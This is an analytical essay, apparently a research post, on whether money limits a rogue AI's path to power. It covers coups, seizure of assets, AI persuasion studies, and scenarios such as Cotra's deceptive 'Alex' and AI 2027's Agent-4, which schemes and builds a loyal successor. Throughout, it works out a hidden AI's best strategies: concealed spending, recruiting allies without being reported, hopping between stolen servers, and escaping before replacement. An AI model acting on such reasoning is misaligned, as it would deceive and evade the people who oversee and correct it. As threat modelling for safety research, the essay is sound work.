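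Critics accept much of Singh's theory but think he neglects loyalty. Orbach points to Germany in July 1944, when both sides assumed soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, mentions a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the messages but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

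If the critics are right, a buyer has to overcome loyalty as well as doubts about who will win. A rogue AI could fake reports that a coup had succeeded, but it would still need officers with troops to start one. A general would also have to lead the coup, because the AI has no military rank.

### What an army costs

A rich actor could try to build an army instead of buying an existing one. The table compares some large private incomes with military budgets for 2024, most of which are estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

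| | Per year |
|---|---|
| United States military | $997 billion |
| Russian military | $149 billion |
| Apple's net profit, fiscal 2024 | $94 billion |
| German military | $88 billion |
| Swedish military | $12 billion |
| Best-paid hedge fund manager of 2022 | About $4 billion |
| Estonian military | About $1.4 billion |
| 56,000 AI copies in the gig-work example | $1.1 billion |

The AI in the last row couldn't quite pay for Estonia's armed forces. It would also start from nothing, whereas established armies own equipment bought over decades. Cheap weapons narrow the gap somewhat. In Ukraine, drones costing a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks worth millions.

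Apple earns more than Germany spends on its military, but it has no army because governments don't let companies have one. Makers of fighter jets, tanks and missiles need permission to export them, and governments that buy them usually have to promise not to pass them on. A private customer with $10 billion can't order a squadron of F-35s, and another billion wouldn't help, because the obstacle is government permission.

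### How governments take wealth away

An actor that looks dangerous can also lose the money it already has, because bank balances and shares are claims that others can stop honoring.

Governments have several ways to cancel such claims. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In 2003, Russia arrested the main owner of the oil company Yukos. It then demanded billions in back taxes from the company and auctioned off its largest production unit, which ended up with a state-owned rival. Sanctions cut their target off from suppliers as well as banks, because American companies are not allowed to deal with anyone on the US government's main sanctions list.

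A government can stop wealth from turning into power just by refusing a license. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payment company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder criticized them in public. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion.

Some wealth is harder to seize. No bank can freeze bitcoin if its owner holds the passwords. But the companies behind some other cryptocurrencies can freeze them, and even bitcoin is useful only if somebody accepts it. If the AI keeps chips in its own building, they still need electricity, and the police can enter.

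Governments usually hesitate to take property because doing so frightens investors and leads to lawsuits. They would have much less reason to hesitate with a known rogue AI, which has no right to sue and whose losses would worry few other owners. So $1 billion would be less secure for the AI than for a person.

### When spending more achieves less

An AI has to spend money to gain influence, but every payment is also a chance for someone to notice it. A simple model shows what follows if discovery means losing everything. Let s be the AI's yearly spending in millions of dollars. Assume that its influence grows with the square root of s, so that four times the spending brings twice the influence, and that its chance of staying hidden for the year is e^(−s/k), where e is about 2.718. A larger k means the AI is better hidden. Then

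expected influence = √s × e^(−s/k)

The table uses k = 200. The units of influence are arbitrary.

| Yearly spending | Influence if hidden | Chance of staying hidden | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 5.0 | 88% | 4.4 |
| $50 million | 7.1 | 78% | 5.5 |
| $100 million | 10.0 | 61% | 6.1 |
| $200 million | 14.1 | 37% | 5.2 |
| $400 million | 20.0 | 14% | 2.7 |

The best level of spending is k/2, or $100 million. An AI with $1 billion should leave $900 million unspent, and another billion would not increase its expected influence. If it became better at hiding and k doubled to 400, it could spend $200 million, and its expected influence would rise by about 41%, to 8.6. Money is the binding constraint only until the AI can afford the best level of spending, after which secrecy is.

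The numbers are invented, but the best level would be finite even without the square root. If influence grew in direct proportion to spending, the best level would be k, or $200 million.

Other assumptions matter more. If only a project of at least $400 million would be useful to the AI, it may accept the 14% chance of staying hidden. Influence could also make exposure less likely, for instance if the AI has bribed the officials who would investigate it. Spending might then become safer above a certain level, and the AI would have a reason to save up and pass that level quickly.

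### AI that persuades better than experts

All these ceilings come from a world where people do the persuading and fighting. AI could raise the first by making persuasion better and cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

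The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AIs' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. An AI restricted to a debater's speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which would help an AI that is willing to lie.

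Among participants the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI outside a study may struggle to reach people at all, because platforms check who is using them and most people pay little attention to politics.

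Changing people's opinions on policy is also more like campaigning on a ballot measure than in a general election, since participants had no candidate's party to follow. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigns can already persuade people in votes on ballot measures. Hackenburg and colleagues do cite earlier work in which AI shifted voters' preferences, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models with real campaign advertisements and presents the models as a powerful alternative. It is unclear how much of these effects would last until election day, when both sides can use the same models.

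Cost estimates lead to a similar conclusion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, but finds traditional campaigning much easier to scale up. The $100 figure is optimistic for a general election. If contact persuades one voter in 800, contacting each voter would have to cost no more than 12.5 cents to match it.

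Better persuasion would probably help a rogue AI more with a few important people than with millions of voters. It could talk to a possible ally every day, so the effect would have less time to fade. An AI that can win allies by talking to them also needs less money to pay them.

### Force without soldiers

AI could push the limit on how much force money can buy far higher. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need many people to cooperate. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule by force has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. AI workers and military robots would obey whoever controlled them.

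The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three threats. Plotters could subvert an existing military, elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power, and private groups could build AI-controlled armed forces. Secret loyalties built into an AI during its development could make any of these hard to detect.

Singh's coordination problem would largely disappear in an army of robots. Human officers wait to see what the others will do, but copies of one AI with the same instructions don't have to guess. Whoever controlled the robots would already have what the $900 million for 100 officers was meant to buy.

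These arguments are mainly about people who misuse AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that such people would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust the AI with the coup and would have few humans to control it. An AI in that position needs no money, because whoever deployed it has already bought the weapons.

A rogue AI outside any military would have to buy its own armed force, and owning robots or compute would not be enough. The robots would have to do nearly everything soldiers do, including repairs and supply, or the AI would still depend on human workers who could leave. The AI would also need sole control of the robots, because many modern machines depend on software updates from their maker, who could disable a fleet remotely. Someone would have to sell the AI thousands of robots that could carry weapons, or the factory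 to make them, without telling the authorities.

The AI would then have to survive the government's first response. Even a site like Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" needs power, spare parts and ammunition, and a government could cut off all three before attacking. Compute is harder to turn into force than robots are, because chips can't hold a building. The AI could use them for force only by controlling weapons, either its own or hacked ones.

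If all these conditions held, money would buy force much more directly than it does today, but for governments too. Suppose a military robot costs $100,000 a year, including repairs and ammunition. The AI with $1.1 billion a year could keep 11,000 of them, and Germany's military budget could pay for about 880,000. The AI would have a chance only if governments were slow to buy robots of their own, or if it could also take control of theirs.

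## Which capability profiles make money the main constraint

An AI rich enough to reach these limits would no longer be short of money. Many AIs would fail long before then because they lacked something else, and some would hardly need money. The outcome depends on the AI's capability profile and on who pays for the machines it runs on.

One test for comparing profiles is whether, at each stage, doubling the AI's cash would raise its chance of success more than doubling any other input. Halving the chance of discovery in effect doubles secrecy, since an AI with a 10% chance of discovery each month stays hidden for ten months on average, and one with a 5% chance stays hidden for twenty. Similarly, halving the error rate doubles reliability. If the AI has none of an input, the test adds a first unit instead, as with the rich AI that had no helper.

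### A human-level AI outside any company

The argument about money applies best to an escaped AI that matches skilled people at everything but exceeds them at nothing. Its first problem is paying rent on the chips it runs on. The large model in the earlier example needs 160 chips, which cost $720 an hour, so $500,000 would keep it running for 29 days. If its first clients pay after 45 days, it shuts down before it receives anything.

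At this stage, money is the AI's binding constraint. Doubling its cash would let it run for 58 days, long enough to collect its first payments. Having twice as many clients or chip sellers wouldn't save it, because none of them would get the money to it sooner. A helper could save it only by lending it money.

### One exceptional skill

An AI that is far better than people at hacking can run on stolen servers instead of renting them. Suppose it keeps each set of servers for 48 hours and needs 22 of those hours to copy its weights to the next set. That leaves 26 hours for other work. If it could keep each set for 96 hours, it would have 74 hours for other work, almost three times as many. More money wouldn't add any hours as long as it ran only on stolen servers, so its main constraint is how long it can keep them.

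In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, the company's safety team finds that its model Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But the team doubts how well it could keep this up for weeks. Such an AI could still use money to get things it can't steal through a network, such as a building or a person's help.

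Exceptional skill at persuasion mainly reduces the number of people who have to know about the AI. Suppose it needs ten allies who know what it is, and each person it approaches has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The table shows how its chance of staying hidden depends on how often people agree to help.

| People who agree | Approaches needed | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
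| 1 in 20 | 200 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 5 | 50 | 61% |

Doubling the success rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 almost triples the chance of staying hidden. Doubling the pay the AI offers would probably help less, since higher pay also attracts informers. Allies can also bring their own money and rent servers in their own names. This AI's main constraint is therefore reaching the right people before somebody reports it. Persuasion may also have limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country.

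An AI that is brilliant at research is still short of money, because its experiments need chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. They do as many hours of work as 15 million people, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. Yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough compute for their experiments.

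An escaped research AI would have far less compute than OpenBrain. With twice the money, it could rent twice as many chips and run about twice as many experiments, so money is its main constraint until sellers start refusing to deal with it. It could save money by choosing problems that take more thought than compute. This is partly why Agent-4 studies how its own network works.

Research could eventually make the AI far more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would defeat people by means they can't foresee. Such an AI would have decisive technological superiority, so it wouldn't meet the argument's second premise. It might briefly need money for its first steps, but a shortage of money wouldn't protect people for long.

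### An AI that people already trust

An AI company or government gives an AI working inside it the compute, accounts and legal cover it needs to do its job, so the AI doesn't have to pay rent or find clients. This is the strongest alternative to the view that money is the bottleneck, because the AI may need only human-level ability to get such a position.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes how a takeover could begin this way. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex by rewarding it when people approve of its work on many kinds of tasks. Misleading the evaluators sometimes earns more reward than honesty, so Alex learns to make its behavior look good, even when that conflicts with what Magma intends. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research.

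Copies of Alex make money for Magma through better products, trading or new drugs, and Magma can spend it on hardware to run more copies. The copies also design better chips and find ways to think with less compute. Alex therefore multiplies without owning anything, because Magma pays for the hardware. As research speeds up, Magma's staff understand less of what the copies are doing and judge them by crude results such as profits. Cotra argues that taking control would eventually serve almost any goal Alex might have.

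She presents this as a simplified story and doesn't expect events to follow it exactly. It assumes Magma builds the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions against a takeover. The copies fit decades of innovation into months, so as a group they are far above human level before they try to seize power. The story is therefore better evidence that a trusted AI can multiply without money than that a human-level one could finish a takeover.

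In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is misaligned but has no reason to escape, because OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility as long as it seems aligned. Safety researchers eventually find signs that it is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two of the six had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4, no matter how much money the AI had saved.

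Doubling its money would barely help an AI inside OpenBrain, which spends $40 billion on compute in 2026. If the AI had secretly saved $1 million, that would pay for 0.0025% as much compute, and $2 million would pay for 0.005%. Moving the money might also expose the AI. It would gain far more from a little more trust from the people who decide what it may do.

After the committee's vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which gains influence by advising officials, lobbying for OpenBrain and convincing the military that it needs new weapons. Investors put trillions of dollars into special zones where Agent-5 manages factory construction. Agent-5 is superintelligent, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would make sense even if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That may be true of its rise to influence, but its factories follow designs generations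 ahead of anything people have, so the later part of the story depends on superhuman engineering.

### How long trust lasts

An AI inside a company can lose everything at once if its developer switches it off or replaces it. Developers replace their models often, and a new model may not share the old one's goals. Agent-4 avoids this by designing Agent-5 to serve it, using 300,000 superhuman researchers who work at 60 times human speed. People don't yet know how to give an AI exactly the goals they choose, and an AI with human-level skills might not work it out either.

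An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon therefore has a reason to escape. It would then have to pay to rent computers, like any other escaped AI, so money would become its main constraint after all.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether existing AI agents could start a rogue deployment inside companies, meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

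The companies took part voluntarily, and each could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. The finding about small deployments may therefore be more reliable than any impression the report gives of how prepared the companies are.

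Agents in a small rogue deployment would run on their developer's chips, so they would need no money. They would struggle to survive until they could do something important. In August 2026, Cotra helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes her as writing that the break-in, compared with incidents six months earlier, "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects a takeover of this kind to begin with the AI company itself.

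According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra reasons that if agents established a lasting hidden group, they could bring newer models into it and weaken the company's security while people kept handing AI more of the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that also took part in the investigation, argues that coordination between agents could leave a lasting foothold even if each agent cared mostly about its current task. Cotra's percentage is an impression of how serious the incident was, not an estimate of how likely a takeover is. Nothing in the sequence she describes requires the agents to earn money.

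People can gain power from inside an AI company in much the same way. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive uses his access to the company's systems to make its AIs secretly loyal to him. He succeeds because employees grant him permissions and the government later trusts the AIs. Members of the project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AIs don't themselves take over. They add that if an AI exploited the chief executive and later turned on him, it would look basically the same from outside.

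### An AI that fails at long tasks

Some AIs can do almost any short task but lose track of longer ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare one of their fictional models, Agent-1, to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Real models had this weakness in 2025. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) lists the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.

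Suppose such an AI has a 5% chance each day of making a mistake that ruins its plan. The table compares halving that chance with having enough money for a second attempt.

| Length of plan | One attempt | Two attempts | One attempt, half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 38% | 47% |
| 90 days | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A second attempt is almost as useful as better reliability for the 30-day plan, but much less useful for the 90-day plan. The table also assumes that the first failure doesn't alert anyone. If it does, the second attempt is less likely to succeed. The AI could pay human managers, who might catch mistakes in ordinary business, but they could do much less for a plan that the AI had to hide from them. Reliability is therefore the main constraint for long plans, while money may be the main constraint for short ones that the AI can safely repeat.

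### The profiles compared

| Profile | Binding constraint at first | What money still buys | Does doubling cash help most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level at everything, outside any company | Rent | Servers, errands and legal cover | Yes |
| Far better at hacking | Keeping stolen servers | People and buildings | No |
| Far better at persuasion | Reaching the right people unnoticed | Advertising and allies' expenses | Rarely |
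| Far better at research, outside any company | Compute for experiments | Chips and laboratory work | Yes, while sellers accept it |
| Human-level, inside a company or government | Continued trust | Servers elsewhere | No |
| Unreliable on long tasks | Reliability | Second attempts and human managers | Only for short, repeatable plans |

Money is the clear bottleneck in only two of the six rows. Both describe AIs that have to rent their own compute and can't easily take it or persuade people to provide it.

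### How the constraint moves

Even for a human-level AI outside any company, cash is the main constraint only for a while. Once the AI can pay its rent, it has to increase its income. If it reinvests its profit at a steady rate, starting with twice the cash saves it one doubling time. In the earlier examples, the doubling time was 124 days for an AI that buys hardware and six days for one that rents by the month.

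The renting AI is still short of money at this stage, but finding more work would help it more than extra starting cash. If it sold 60% of its hours instead of 30%, its margin would rise from $7 to $16 an hour, and it would grow from ten copies to 10,000 in about 26 days instead of 60. That would save 34 days, while doubling its starting cash would save six.

Next, the AI may run out of suppliers willing to rent it chips. Suppose those suppliers own 2,000 chips in total, or about 0.01% of the world's AI chips. These can run 4,800 copies, which would earn about $294 million a year at a margin of $7 an hour each. The AI can't use this profit, or another $294 million, to rent more chips, because nobody else will rent to it. Another willing supplier with 2,000 chips would double its compute.

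It could spend the money on political influence or armed force instead. But in the earlier model of spending and discovery, the best spending level was $100 million a year, so this AI would already earn almost three times as much as it could safely use. At that point it needs secrecy, loyal people or a protector more than cash. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry most that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Such an ally would probably want the AI's research or hacking most.

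The main constraint therefore usually shifts from survival to income, then to access to sellers, and finally to converting wealth into power. An AI can also start at a later stage or skip one. A large theft can take an AI straight from struggling to survive to lacking sellers, while an AI that already advises a government starts close to power.

The time available also matters. In *AI 2027*, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. *AI 2027* describes a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, which gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. An escaped AI that rents its hardware could grow to 10,000 copies within even the shortest period. One that buys its hardware would need about three years and five months, and much better models might have replaced it in the market by then.

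### Which profile different writers expect

Much of the disagreement about money is about which kind of AI will come first. Karnofsky and Shulman stress the number of copies. If the number of copies is what matters, money mainly constrains a lone AI that has to pay for its own copies, as in Karnofsky's restricted scenario.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive danger to come from superintelligence, so they would see a human-level AI's lack of money as a brief delay at most. Cotra, like Kokotajlo's group, expects people to give AIs power by putting them to work, first on AI research and then in government and the military. These views overlap. Cotra and Karnofsky agree that AIs could multiply inside a company, but their agreement isn't independent, since she published her 2022 account on his blog and called him a colleague.

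The expectation that people will put AIs in charge has the most support from events so far. Companies already give agents access to their code and computers, and they pay for the compute. There is much less evidence that anyone would keep trusting AIs this way after clear warning signs. In *AI 2027*, the decision whether to continue depends on two votes out of ten.

### Where the systems of late 2026 fit

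The argument assumes an AI that is roughly human-level at everything, which no leading system in late 2026 is. AI agents have broken into well-defended companies, and developers rely on them for much of their own research, but they are still bad at running a business. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains this pattern using METR's findings. The best models METR tested could complete nearly all of its software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 to 20 hours. They were much weaker at messy work that requires judgment and provides little feedback.

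A programmer can run a program, see the error and try again within seconds, but a business owner who gets no reply to an email doesn't learn whether the price was too high, the product was bad or nobody read it. For the same reason, developers can reward a model for code that passes a test more easily than for good business judgment.

Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, but it earned nothing in any of its four runs. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, seven models with $300 each made no genuine sales either. Opus had almost 17 times as much cash as each of those models and did no better, which suggests that cash wasn't what these agents lacked most, though the trials also differed in their models and rules.

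The models in METR's study date from early 2026, and newer ones are more capable. But in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Current systems therefore combine three rows of the table. They are unusually good at hacking and at parts of research, but unreliable at long tasks without clear feedback. Most also run on machines that a developer or customer pays for. Better judgment would probably help such a system more than an extra million dollars.

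This pattern may mean that no AI is ever at human level in every skill at once. If business judgment is the last skill to reach human level, hacking and research will probably be far above human level by then. By the time an AI could earn money, it might therefore no longer need it.

But an AI that hacks far better than any person gains little from that skill if companies protect themselves with equally good AIs. If other AIs also guard against fraud and manipulation, the escaped AI may have no exceptional advantage left. It would then have to buy most of what it needs, and money could again be its main constraint.
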